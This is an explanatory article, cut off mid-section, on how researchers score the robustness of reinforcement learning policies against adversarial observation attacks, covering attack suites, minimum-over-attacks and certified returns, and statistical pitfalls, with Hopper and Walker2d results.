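# Measuring the robustness of reinforcement learning policies by their minimum return over many attacks and by certified return

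## Policies, attacks and the scores used to judge them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error, using rewards. The trained program, called a policy, repeatedly reads an observation of its surroundings and picks an action, which changes the surroundings and earns a reward. Policies play video games and control robots. Like image classifiers, they can fail when someone makes small, well-chosen changes to their inputs. Since 2017, researchers have built attacks that find such changes and scores that measure how well a policy withstands them.

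Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is a standard test. At each step its policy reads 11 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and sets the torque at three joints. The robot earns more reward the faster it moves forward, plus a bonus for each step it stays upright. Each run, called an episode, ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps, and the return is the sum of the episode's rewards. A well-trained policy earns a return of more than 3,000. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner whose policy reads 17 numbers. Unlike in Hopper, a fall does not end the episode and running backwards earns negative reward.

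An observation attack alters the numbers the policy receives without directly changing the robot's posture. If the policy receives a slightly wrong torso angle, it may set torques suited to a different posture, and a series of such errors can make the robot fall. Faulty sensors can distort observations in a similar way.

### The decision process with an attacker in it

The usual formal description comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on Observations*. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $p(s'|s,a)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, a reward $R(s,a,s')$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Their state-adversarial Markov decision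 process adds one element: a set $B(s)$ of the observations that an attacker may present when the true state is $s$. An attack is then a function $\nu$ with $\nu(s) \in B(s)$ for every state. The expected return of policy $\pi$ under attack $\nu$ over an episode of $T$ steps is

$$J(\pi,\nu)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\,|\,\nu(s_t)),\quad s_{t+1}\sim p(\cdot\,|\,s_t,a_t).$$

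The attack affects the return only through the policy's choice of action, and the next state still depends on the true current state. With no attack, $\nu_0(s)=s$, the formula gives the clean return. Theoretical work usually discounts the rewards, while result tables usually report their undiscounted sum.

For a fixed policy, the lowest discounted return that any attack can cause from state $s$ satisfies

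$$V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

The attacker picks the false observation $\hat s$ that minimises the immediate reward plus the return that follows, assuming it will also attack optimally later. Zhang and colleagues proved that applying this rule repeatedly converges to the true worst case from any starting guess. The calculation is practical for a small grid of states, but not for Hopper's 11 continuous variables.

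A year later, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) carried out the exact calculation for a small grid with one target and several traps. The policy was optimal and used no neural network, yet an attacker that could shift the observed position by only one cell repeatedly sent the agent into a trap. A policy that remembered past observations could defeat the same attacker almost completely. Some of the weakness therefore lies in the policy's behaviour and would remain even if a neural network processed its inputs perfectly.

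The equation also shows how to build strong attacks. When the policy is fixed, the attacker faces a Markov decision process in which its action is the false observation and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, had already described this construction and concluded that an attacker can use reinforcement learning to find the best attack even without knowing the policy or the environment's dynamics.

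### Budgets

Without a limit the attacker could replace the observation altogether, so every result holds for a stated attack budget. The most common budget is a limit per step, $\|\nu(s)-s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$, so no single input may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The usual value on Hopper is 0.075. In their 2020 experiments on simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues scaled the limit by the standard deviation of each variable, because positions and speeds have very different ranges. For Atari games they allowed a change of 1/255, which is one brightness level of a pixel. The attacker may use the full per-step limit at each of Hopper's 1,000 steps.

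A total budget limits the attack over a whole episode. One version limits the combined size of the alterations $\delta_t=\nu(s_t)-s_t$, for example $\sum_t\|\delta_t\|_2^2\le B^2$, and lets the attacker use the whole budget at one critical step or spread it over many. Another limits the number of steps at which the attacker interferes. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, counted these steps on CartPole, a task where the policy balances a pole on a cart for up to 500 points. Their attacker could force the action with the lowest estimated value at any step it chose. Three policies, trained with DQN, PPO and A2C, each lost about 490 points to an average of seven to nine forced actions. With a cap of five, the losses were 462.5 for DQN, 268.2 for PPO and 224 for A2C. Policies with similar losses at one budget can therefore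 differ widely at a smaller one, so a score is hard to interpret without its budget.

### The attacks that result tables name

The baseline attack is random noise, in which the attacker draws each alteration at random from the allowed range, without optimisation or training. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017) proposed a stronger version that draws several samples at each step and keeps the one that leads the policy to the action with the lowest estimated value.

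Most other attacks follow a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the observation have the largest effect on a chosen quantity. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps in that direction and moves back into the allowed range whenever a step leaves it. In tables for Atari games, "PGD" usually means an attack that weakens the policy's preference for the action it would have taken on the true observation, until the policy chooses a different action. This attack accounts for only the current time step and needs no training. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single gradient step and so needs less computation.

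Pattanaik and colleagues pointed out that making the best action less likely does not necessarily make the worst one more likely. Their critic attack, which some tables list as MinQ, uses the critic, a network that estimates the return still to come after a given action and that many algorithms train alongside the policy. The attack shifts the observation so that the policy picks an action with a low estimated return. It requires no training beyond the policy's own. The critic's estimates cover future steps but assume that nobody will interfere from the next step on, so the attack still plans one step at a time. Russo and Proutiere therefore regard such attacks as a first-order approximation of the optimal one. If the critic has learned poorly or its gradients are uninformative, the attack fails and the policy looks robust.

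Because of that weakness, Zhang and colleagues introduced two attacks in 2020 that do not use the policy's own critic. The maximal action difference attack (MAD, or MaxDiff in some tables) searches for the observation $\hat s$ that maximises $\|\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\|^2$, the squared distance between the actions the policy takes on the true and false observations. It uses only the current step, needs no training and does not check whether the changed action is worse. Robust SARSA (RS) first trains a new critic for the fixed policy from its observed behaviour, with extra training that keeps the critic's estimates stable under small perturbations. It then runs the critic attack with this new critic, choosing its alterations step by step as MAD does.

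SA-RL, from Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper, implements the attacker's decision process. A second neural network observes the true state, outputs an alteration, and learns by reinforcement learning to minimise the policy's total reward over many steps. It can do less damage now to do more later. Because it can treat the policy as part of the environment, it needs no access to the policy's internals. On HalfCheetah, earlier attacks could bring the robot almost to a halt, while SA-RL made it run backwards and earn a return of −660. Older tables call this attack "optimal", in quotation marks, because a network trained for a limited time may not find the true optimum.

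SA-RL must learn alterations with as many dimensions as the observation, which has 11 for Hopper but more than 28,000 for an Atari policy that reads four frames of 84 by 84 pixels. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduces PA-AD, an attack designed to avoid this problem. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, decides which way to push the policy's action, and an "actor" uses gradients to compute the alteration within the budget that pushes the action furthest that way. PA-AD plans over many steps and must be trained, and unlike SA-RL, it needs access to the policy's network.

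*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups RS, SA-RL and PA-AD as learned attacks because each must be trained before use. A learned attacker's strength depends on its training settings, such as the learning rate. If an attack lowers a policy's return only slightly, the policy may be robust or the attacker may be badly trained.

### The scores

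A suite is the finite set of attacks, with their settings, that an evaluation runs against a policy. Let $\nu_1,\dots,\nu_n$ be the attacks in a suite, and let $\mathcal N$ be the set of all attacks within the budget, including undiscovered ones. The table applies the definitions to one Hopper policy trained with PPO and without any defence. Sun and colleagues tested this policy under five attacks at a per-step budget of 0.075 and reported its clean return and its return under each attack. The combined scores are calculated from those returns.

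| Score | Definition | Hopper policy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean return | $J(\pi,\nu_0)$ | 3,167 |
| Single-attack return | $J(\pi,\nu_i)$ | noise 2,101; MAD 1,410; RS 794; SA-RL 636; PA-AD 160 |
| Minimum over attacks | $\min_i J(\pi,\nu_i)$ | 160 |
| Mean attacked return | $\frac1n\sum_i J(\pi,\nu_i)$ | 1,020 |
| CVaR over attacks, worst 40% | average of the lowest 40% of the $J(\pi,\nu_i)$ | 398 |
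| Relative drop | (minimum − clean return) / clean return | −95% |
| Worst-case return | $\inf_{\nu\in\mathcal N}J(\pi,\nu)$ | unknown |
| Certified return | a proved number $C$ with $C\le J(\pi,\nu)$ for every $\nu\in\mathcal N$ | none computed |

The return under a single attack is an expectation, which the reported figure estimates, here from 50 episodes. The "±" beside such figures is usually the standard deviation between episodes. For random noise on this policy it is 793, so the standard error of the average is about 112. Some papers don't use the plain average. For example, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results and so leaves out the worst episodes. The figure for a single attack may also be a minimum itself, since researchers commonly train RS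 and SA-RL with several settings and report the lowest result.

Different papers call the minimum return over attacks "worst", "best attack" (meaning best for the attacker) or "worst across attacks".

Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, conditional value at risk (CVaR) describes the worst episodes of one policy. Andam and colleagues apply it to attackers by averaging the returns under the worst $100\alpha$ per cent of the attackers in a suite. At $\alpha=1$ this is the mean attacked return, and when $\alpha$ is so small that only one attacker remains it is the minimum. They recommend a small $\alpha$ where rare failures are unacceptable and a larger one where performance against a broader range of attacks also matters. Averaging over a small tail requires a large suite, since with five attacks the CVaR of the worst 1 per cent is just the minimum.

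The last two rows of the table, unlike the others, refer to every possible attack. A policy's worst-case return is defined even if no one can compute it. It is at most the minimum return over any suite of attacks and at least any valid certified return. Many certified returns hold at a stated confidence, such as 99%, because their proofs rely on sampled episodes. These are mostly for smoothed policies, which add random noise to each observation before acting. An average certified return is the mean of certified returns over a set of budgets, start states or training seeds, and has no definite meaning unless that set is named.

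A bound that holds for every attack can be too loose to be useful. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues proved that any attack reduces the discounted return by at most $\alpha D$, where $D$ is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that an allowed false observation can cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. The factor $\alpha$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ of CVaR) equals $2[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]$ times the largest possible reward per step, $R_{\max}$. Subtracting $\alpha D$ from the clean return gives a certified return. With the common choice $\gamma=0.99$, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 $R_{\max}$, but no two discounted returns can differ by more than 200 $R_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only if $D$ is below about 0.01.

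The same paper reports another kind of certificate, the share of a policy's actions that no allowed alteration can change. This share reaches 0.969 for a policy with the paper's defence on the Atari game RoadRunner. It is not a certified return, because at one of the remaining steps an attacker may steer the game into states that the test episodes never visited.

### How reporting changed

The first papers on such attacks were meant to show that policies were vulnerable at all, so one attack was enough. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) ran FGSM against policies for four Atari games and measured the size of the alteration in three ways. They plotted average return over ten episodes against the budget, with one curve for each measure, and did not combine the curves. In many cases, a budget of 0.001 on pixel values between 0 and 1, which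 is smaller than the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image, cut the return by at least half.

By 2019, robustness measures were being criticized for depending on a particular attack. Behzadan and Hsu wanted a measure "independent of the attack type" and proposed training an attacker for each policy, but their results then depended on how well the attacker was trained.

The "Best Attack" column had appeared by 2020, in Zhang and colleagues' results for six simulated robot tasks. They ran the critic attack, MAD, RS and a combination of RS and MAD, and used the lowest of the four returns as the final score. The strongest attack on policies without a defence varied by task. It was MAD on Hopper and the four-legged Ant, RS on the two-legged Walker2d, and the combination on the other three. For Atari games, the same paper used only PGD. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning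 through Adversarial Loss* (2020) proposed Greedy Worst-Case Reward as a surrogate for the worst-case return.

The attack suites then grew quickly. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues defined a policy's "best attack" score as its lowest return under six types of attack, which amounted to hundreds of attackers per policy across all settings. To limit the influence of lucky training runs, they trained 21 policies per method, attacked them all and reported the one with median robustness. In the same year, Sun and colleagues instead judged policies by their average return across five attacks.

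Recent papers have begun to include the size of the attack suite in the score's name. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), which tests policies on a small grid over 500 random seeds, reports "worst-of-9" and "worst-of-15" scores, and also "worst-of-10" and "worst-of-16", which add a run with no attack. Adding this run is sensible because a policy can earn more under a weak attack than its clean return. In the 2020 robot results, an undefended policy on Ant averaged 1,898 under the critic attack and 1,750 with no attack. On the grid, the extra run did not change the scores of the three policies compared, because their clean return was never the lowest.

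## What a minimum over attacks can and cannot show

Nobody can compute the worst-case return of most policies, so researchers approach it from two sides. Attacks give numbers at or above it, and proofs give numbers at or below it. If every attack $\nu_1,\dots,\nu_n$ in a suite respects the budget and $C$ is a valid certified return, then

$$C\;\le\;\inf_{\nu\in\mathcal N}J(\pi,\nu)\;\le\;\min_i J(\pi,\nu_i)\;\le\;J(\pi,\nu_k)\quad\text{for every attack }\nu_k\text{ in the suite.}$$

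The first inequality holds by the definition of a certified return. The second holds because the suite is part of the set of allowed attacks, and the minimum over a larger set can't be higher. The last holds because the minimum of a list can't exceed any entry in it.

A low minimum is much stronger evidence that a policy is fragile than a high minimum is that it is robust. If one attack within the budget cuts a policy's return from 3,000 to 200, the worst-case return is at most 200. A minimum of 2,900 shows only that the attacks in the suite did little damage. The policy may be robust, or the suite may lack an attack that would greatly reduce its return. Adding attacks can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a policy tends to look more robust in a paper that runs fewer attacks.

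The minimum over attacks can also rank two policies in the wrong order. If one policy has a minimum of 2,000 and another has 1,500, the second may still have the higher worst-case return, because the gap between each minimum and the true worst case is unknown. The ranking is certain only when one policy's certified return exceeds the other's minimum over attacks.

### Conditions for the ordering

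All the scores must describe the same policy. Many algorithms train a policy that samples its actions from a distribution, and researchers then test a deterministic version of it, as Sun and colleagues did for their simulated robots. A certificate for one version does not cover the other. The scores must also use the same attack budget, with the inputs scaled in the same way. A limit of 0.075 on raw joint angles permits different attacks from a limit of 0.075 standard deviations.

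The scores must also use the same kind of return. A Hopper policy that earns 3 points at each of 1,000 steps has an undiscounted return of 3,000, but its discounted return at $\gamma=0.99$ is about 300. A certificate of 250 would guarantee most of the discounted return but only about 8% of the undiscounted return.

The ordering holds for exact expected returns but can fail for the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of episodes. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* reports this mean. Suppose that under some attack four episodes in five earn 100 and the fifth earns 1,000. The expected return is 280 and the interquartile mean is 100, so a valid certified return of 250 would lie above the reported score. If four in five instead earn 1,000 and the fifth earns 0, the interquartile mean is 1,000 and does not reflect the failures.

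A certificate also depends on a correct proof. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* points out that Zhang and colleagues omitted a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from one term in deriving their 2020 bound $\alpha D$ on the loss from any attack. The corrected $\alpha$ is $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The correction raises $\alpha$ by only 1% at $\gamma=0.99$, but from $6R_{\max}$ to $8R_{\max}$ at $\gamma=0.5$. A certified return computed with the published constant could therefore be too high.

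### Attacks that do damage only in combination

A suite of attacks can miss a severe weakness even if it contains every part of the attack that exploits it. Suppose an episode has two steps, and the policy's return is 100 unless it errs at both steps, which makes the return 0. Attack A alters the observation at the first step and causes an error there, while attack B causes an error at the second step. Each attack alone leaves the return at 100, so the minimum over the two equals the clean return. An attack that follows A at the first step and B at the second reduces the return to 0.

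A per-step budget permits this combination because it limits each alteration separately. If a total budget let the attacker interfere at only one step, the combined attack would exceed it. The worst case would then be 100, provided no other attack did more damage. The gap between the minimum and the worst case therefore depends on the kind of budget as well as its size.

A suite can include a few combinations of attacks within an episode, but it can't cover them all. With five attacks and an episode of 1,000 steps, there are $5^{1000}$, or about $10^{699}$, ways to choose one attack for each step. On Humanoid, a simulated robot with 376 inputs, Zhang and colleagues reduced the return of an undefended policy to 1,140 with MAD, 1,036 with RS and 884 with a combination of the two. The last two figures differ by about two standard errors, so chance may account for part of the gap.

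The same paper describes a three-state environment in which such a gap reverses the ranking of two policies. The states form a circle, and in each one a policy can stay or move to the next. It earns 1 point for moving from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3. With $\gamma=0.99$, the best policy has a clean return of 100. A policy that stays or moves with equal probability has a clean return of 50. The attacker can report any state in place of the true one.

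Suppose the episode starts in state 2 and the suite contains only attacks that misreport a single state. The best policy gets at least 99 points under each of them. But if the attacker misreports all three states, the policy chooses wrongly every time and its return is 0. The random policy still gets 50, because its actions don't depend on its observations. The suite therefore makes the best policy look far more robust than the random policy (99 against 50), even though its worst-case return is lower (0 against 50).

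### Choosing the attack by start state

Most published minima are taken over average returns from many episodes, which can begin in different states. Averaging before taking the minimum can hide a weakness. Suppose half of all episodes start on the left and half on the right. Under attack A, the policy earns 100 points from the left start and 0 from the right, and attack B reverses these returns. The policy averages 50 under each attack, so the minimum of the means is 50. Taking the lower return for each start and then averaging gives 0.

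In general,

$$\inf_{\nu\in\mathcal N}J(\pi,\nu)\;\le\;\mathbb E_{s_0}\Big[\min_i J(\pi,\nu_i\,|\,s_0)\Big]\;\le\;\min_i\,\mathbb E_{s_0}\big[J(\pi,\nu_i\,|\,s_0)\big],$$

where $J(\pi,\nu_i\,|\,s_0)$ is the expected return from start state $s_0$. Taking the minimum first gives a number closer to the worst case, and it needs no new attacks.

The result of 0 is legitimate because an attacker could carry out the attack that produces it. The attacker sees the true state before choosing a false observation, so it can use B from the left and A from the right. Episodes from both starts may later pass through the same state, and the attacker must then remember where the episode began. The bound still covers this attacker because, when the policy is fixed and has no memory, the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process. In such a process, no strategy that uses the past can lower the return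 further than the best strategy that uses only the current state. If episodes have a time limit, the current state must include the number of steps left.

Recording the lowest return in each episode can understate the worst-case return, because it chooses the attack after seeing the episode's random events. Suppose there is only one start state and the environment tosses a coin after the attacker has acted. Under attack A, the policy scores 100 on heads and 0 on tails, and under attack B it does the reverse, so each attack has an expected return of 50. An evaluator who runs both attacks with the same coin toss and records the lower return will record 0 every time, but only an attacker who could predict the toss would achieve that. In Russo and Proutiere's formulation, the attacker observes the current state and picks the false observation before the policy acts and the reward and next state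 are determined, so it can use the result of a toss only once that result is part of the state. If A and B are the only attacks allowed, the worst-case return is therefore 50, and the recorded 0 could lie below a valid certified return.

This distinction affects evaluations that take a minimum for each random seed, the number that fixes a simulator's random draws. If the simulator, the policy and the attacks are deterministic after the start, the seed fixes only the start state, so the minimum per seed is valid. Otherwise, the evaluator should run each attack several times from each start, average the returns for each attack from that start, and then take the lowest average.

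When researchers train several policies with the same method, they should find each policy's minimum return over the attacks before taking an average or median over policies, because a real attacker can tailor the attack to the policy it faces. Zhang and colleagues followed this order, attacking at least 15 policies per method and plotting the distribution of each policy's lowest return.

### Errors from a limited number of episodes

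If a policy's returns under an attack have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between episodes, the average over $m$ episodes has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt m$. Each attack's average is about equally likely to be too high or too low, but the lowest of several averages tends to be too low, because an attack is more likely to have the lowest average when its episodes happened to have low returns.

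The bias is largest when all attacks are equally strong. Suppose $K$ attacks have the same true expected return, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation. The table shows how far the lowest estimate falls below the true expected return on average, first in standard errors and then in points, assuming that episode returns have a standard deviation of 1,000 points. The standard error is 141 points with 50 episodes per attack and 32 points with 1,000 episodes.

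| Number of attacks $K$ | Bias in standard errors | Bias with 50 episodes | Bias with 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 80 | 20 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 180 | 40 |
| 216 | 2.77 | 390 | 90 |
| 2,328 | 3.48 | 490 | 110 |

The last row matches the number of attackers that *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* ran against each policy, with 1,000 episodes per attacker. With only 50 episodes per attacker, a policy whose true mean return was exactly 1,000 under all 2,328 attackers would have an estimated minimum of about 510 on average, well below its true minimum of 1,000. An estimated minimum below a certified return therefore doesn't by itself show that the certificate is wrong.

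The bias also distorts comparisons between policies, because it grows with the spread of a policy's returns. Of two policies with the same true minimum, the one with more variable returns would look much weaker. If the standard deviation were 100 instead of 1,000, the bias with 2,328 attackers and 50 episodes would be only 49 points.

Real suites usually have a smaller bias than the table suggests. When one attack is clearly the strongest, noise rarely changes which attack comes out lowest. In Sun and colleagues' test of an undefended Hopper policy, PA-AD left a return of 160 with a standard error of about 19, and the next strongest attack left 636, so selection bias is negligible. Running all attacks from the same start states also reduces the bias, because an easy or hard set of starts then shifts every estimate in the same direction. If each pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$,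 the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

Close results are common enough for the problem to matter. For one defended Humanoid policy, Zhang and colleagues reported a return of 4,707 under RS and 4,690 under RS and MAD combined, each over 50 episodes. The standard error of that difference is about 260 points, so we cannot tell from these data which attack is stronger.

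The remedy is to use separate episodes for choosing the attack and for measuring it. The evaluator runs the whole suite, picks the attack with the lowest average return, reruns it on fresh episodes and reports only the new average. Because the fresh episodes were not used to choose the attack, their average is an unbiased estimate of the chosen attack's return. If the evaluator narrowly missed the strongest attack in the suite, the result is slightly above the true minimum, but it still estimates a valid upper bound on the worst-case return.

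Running 2,328 attackers for 50 episodes each takes 116,400 episodes. Retesting the one that appears strongest for another 5,000 episodes adds only about 4% to that total and reduces the standard error of its average return to 14 points. If the new average is 1,000, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the worst-case return is below about 1,023. If the evaluator instead retests the ten that appear strongest and reports the lowest new average, this reintroduces a bias of about 1.5 standard errors, but these standard errors are now much smaller.

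Leaving out a strong attack causes an error in the opposite direction, making the minimum too high, and this error can be far larger. On Ant, Sun and colleagues tested a policy trained with SA-PPO, a defence that discourages the policy from changing its actions when its observations change slightly. The policy earned at least 2,511 under random noise, MAD, RS and SA-RL, but PA-AD reduced its return to −1,296 with the same budget. Without PA-AD, the reported minimum would have been more than 3,800 points too high, nearly eight times the largest bias in the table. Running more episodes would not have narrowed that gap, because it would not have made the other four attacks stronger.

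### The optimal attack as a decision problem

The surest way to avoid missing an attack would be to compute the best one. For a fixed policy, this is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the attacker's actions are the false observations $\hat s$. The policy and the environment together form the attacker's environment, with transition probabilities and expected rewards

$$\hat p(s'|s,\hat s)=\sum_a\pi(a|\hat s)\,p(s'|s,a),\qquad \hat r(s,\hat s)=-\sum_a\pi(a|\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,R(s,a,s').$$

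Zhang and colleagues enforced the budget by penalizing the attacker for any false observation outside the allowed set, heavily enough that the attacker never gains from one.

With this construction, results about ordinary decision processes also apply to attacks. Under the usual conditions, there is a deterministic attack that minimises the return from every start state. The worst-case return for a mixture of start states is therefore the average of the worst-case returns from each.

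Zhang and colleagues proved that, when the attacker responds optimally, there may be no single policy without memory that is best from every state. Measuring a given policy's worst case is therefore easier in principle than finding the policy with the best worst case.

For a small environment, a computer can find the optimal attack exactly by repeatedly applying the equation for the worst-case return. Each pass through the states multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so at $\gamma=0.99$ about 690 passes are enough to make it a thousand times smaller. This is difficult in larger environments because they have too many states. Dividing each of Hopper's 11 inputs into only ten levels would give 100 billion states, with many false observations to try in each.

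Russo and Proutiere showed that, for a deterministic policy, the value of a false observation depends only on the action it causes and the return that follows while the attack continues. Attacks that plan one step at a time leave out the effect of later interference on that return. The critic attack is one of these, so it can steer the policy in the wrong direction.

Sun and colleagues proved that each common type of step-by-step attack can fail to find the optimal attack. The numbers in the following example satisfy the conditions of one of their proofs. A policy begins at a fork and goes left or right with equal probability. Going right ends the episode with 50 points. Going left leads to a second choice, where the policy takes an action worth 100 points with probability 0.6 and an action worth nothing with probability 0.4. The attacker can shift the probabilities at each choice by up to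 0.3.

Without an attack, going left is worth 60 points on average and the policy's expected return is 55. An attack that makes the best action less likely at every step therefore lowers the probability of going left at the fork, to 0.2. At the second choice, it lowers the probability of the good action to 0.3, which makes the left branch worth 30. The policy's expected return under this attack is $0.2\times30+0.8\times50=46$.

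The optimal attack steers the policy to the left, because the attacker will interfere again on that branch and reduce its return to 30 points. The expected return is then $0.8\times30+0.2\times50=34$. A critic trained on episodes without attacks estimates a return of 60 for the left branch and 50 for the right, so the critic attack steers the policy to the right, which gives an expected return of 46.

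### Why a trained attacker can miss the optimum

When the worst case can't be calculated exactly, researchers train an attacker by trial and error, as in SA-RL and PA-AD. In SA-RL, introduced by Zhang and colleagues in 2021, a network proposes a change to the observation, and the method moves the altered observation back inside the budget if necessary. Even a badly trained attacker therefore stays within the budget, so the policy's expected return under its attack is a valid, though possibly loose, upper bound on the worst-case return.

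Sun and colleagues distinguish an attack's formulation from the result of training it. A formulation is optimal if every perfect solution of its objective is an optimal attack. SA-RL and PA-AD meet this definition, while the step-by-step attacks do not. Even with an optimal formulation, reinforcement learning in large environments often finds a weaker attack because the attacker never tries the sequences of alterations that would do the most damage.

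The two-step case shows why exploration is difficult. An attacker that causes only one of the two errors receives the same reward as one that does nothing, so its reward doesn't indicate that it is halfway to success. If the damage required ten errors in a row and random exploration caused each with probability 0.1, the attacker would find the full sequence about once in ten billion attempts.

Training an attack can fail, as it did for SA-RL in the Atari game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL and PA-AD for the same number of steps against a DQN policy that scored 21 without an attack. Both attacks had a budget of 0.0002 on pixel values between 0 and 1. PA-AD reduced the score to −21, but SA-RL reduced it only to 20. A simple gradient attack that makes the policy's preferred action less likely reduced it to −10. Because SA-RL had the same budget as PA-AD,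 an optimal SA-RL attack would also have reduced the score to −21.

PA-AD can also miss the strongest attack. In the reported implementation, its actor chooses each alteration with a single gradient step, which only approximates the best alteration. PA-AD found the optimal attack in three small example environments, but on HalfCheetah it reduced an undefended policy's return only to −356, while SA-RL reduced it to −660. The gap is several times the standard error, so PA-AD must have fallen clearly short of the optimum. An evaluator who trusted the proof that its formulation is optimal and ran only PA-AD would have overstated the worst-case return by at least about 300 points.

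Failed attacker training can also affect which policy a paper reports. For each method, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* discards candidate policies that perform poorly in preliminary tests, runs the full set of attacks on the rest and reports the one that does best. If attackers sometimes train badly, this procedure favours policies against which they happened to fail. To correct the error, the evaluator would need to train new attackers against the chosen policy, preferably with different random seeds and settings. Running the same attackers on fresh episodes would not be enough, since the weak ones would probably fail again.

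## Experiments in which a policy withstands one attack and fails another

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports six attacks on policies for four simulated robots. The table gives the Hopper results at a per-step budget of 0.075 for plain PPO and three defences. SA-PPO penalises changed actions. RADIAL-PPO minimises an upper bound on its training loss under any allowed alteration. WocaR-PPO trains an extra network to estimate returns under a worst-case attacker and favours actions with high estimates.

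| Hopper policy | No attack | Random noise | Critic | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,081 | 2,923 | 2,035 | 1,763 | 756 | 79 | 823 | 79 |
| SA-PPO | 3,518 | 2,835 | 3,662 | 3,045 | 1,407 | 1,476 | 1,286 | 1,286 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3,254 | 3,170 | 3,706 | 2,558 | 1,307 | 993 | 1,696 | 993 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,629 | 3,546 | 3,657 | 3,048 | 1,171 | 1,452 | 2,124 | 1,171 |

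Each figure is an average over 50 episodes, without a standard deviation. Because training runs vary widely, the researchers trained 17 agents and reported the median performance for each method.

The strongest attack varies by policy. SA-RL lowers the return of PPO and RADIAL-PPO the most, PA-AD that of SA-PPO, and RS that of WocaR-PPO. The ranking of the policies also depends on the attack. Under PA-AD, WocaR-PPO ranks first with a return of 2,124 and SA-PPO third with 1,286. By the minimum over attacks, SA-PPO's 1,286 ranks first, because RS reduces WocaR-PPO to 1,171. Under random noise, SA-PPO ranks last, behind even PPO, which has no defence.

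Leaving one attack out of the suite could have changed which policy had the highest minimum return. Without SA-RL, it would have been RADIAL-PPO, at 1,307, and without RS, it would have been WocaR-PPO, at 1,452.

Some of these gaps are too small to trust. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) tested similar Hopper policies at the same budget in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* and did report standard deviations. These were 410 for WocaR-PPO under RS, 987 for WocaR-PPO under PA-AD, and 909 for a policy with SA-PPO's penalty under PA-AD. If Li and colleagues' episodes varied as much, the 115-point gap between the two minima is less than one standard error, while the 838-point gap under PA-AD is more than four. The data therefore support WocaR-PPO's lead under PA-AD much better than SA-PPO's lead in minimum return.

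Li and colleagues also tested two versions of their own method, CAR-PPO, which concentrates training on the sampled steps where an alteration would do the most harm. On Hopper, their minimum returns were 1,990 and 1,652, and their returns under PA-AD were 3,232 and 2,640. Each version beat the four older methods on both scores.

On Walker2d, at a budget of 0.05, the attacks disagree even more:

| Walker2d policy | No attack | Random noise | Critic | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD | Minimum |
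|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4,622 | 4,628 | 4,584 | 4,507 | 1,062 | 719 | 336 | 336 |
| SA-PPO | 4,875 | 4,907 | 5,029 | 4,833 | 2,775 | 3,356 | 997 | 997 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 2,531 | 2,170 | 2,063 | 2,316 | 1,239 | 426 | 1,353 | 426 |
| WocaR-PPO | 4,226 | 4,347 | 4,342 | 4,373 | 3,358 | 2,385 | 1,064 | 1,064 |

SA-PPO keeps 99% of its clean return under the MAD attack but only 20% under the PA-AD attack. For undefended PPO, the figures are 98% and 7%. An evaluator who ran only random noise, the critic attack and MAD would have measured a minimum return of 4,507 for undefended PPO and ranked it above WocaR-PPO.

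The four robots and six methods give 24 policies. SA-RL was the strongest attack against ten, PA-AD against nine and RS against five. Random noise, the critic attack and MAD were never the strongest.

### Attacks that change the action without lowering the return

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack chooses the false observation that changes the policy's action most, whether or not the new action is worse. For example, it would choose an observation that changes the torque on a leg in the air by 0.4, which barely lowers the return, over one that changes the torque on the standing leg by 0.2, which makes the robot fall.

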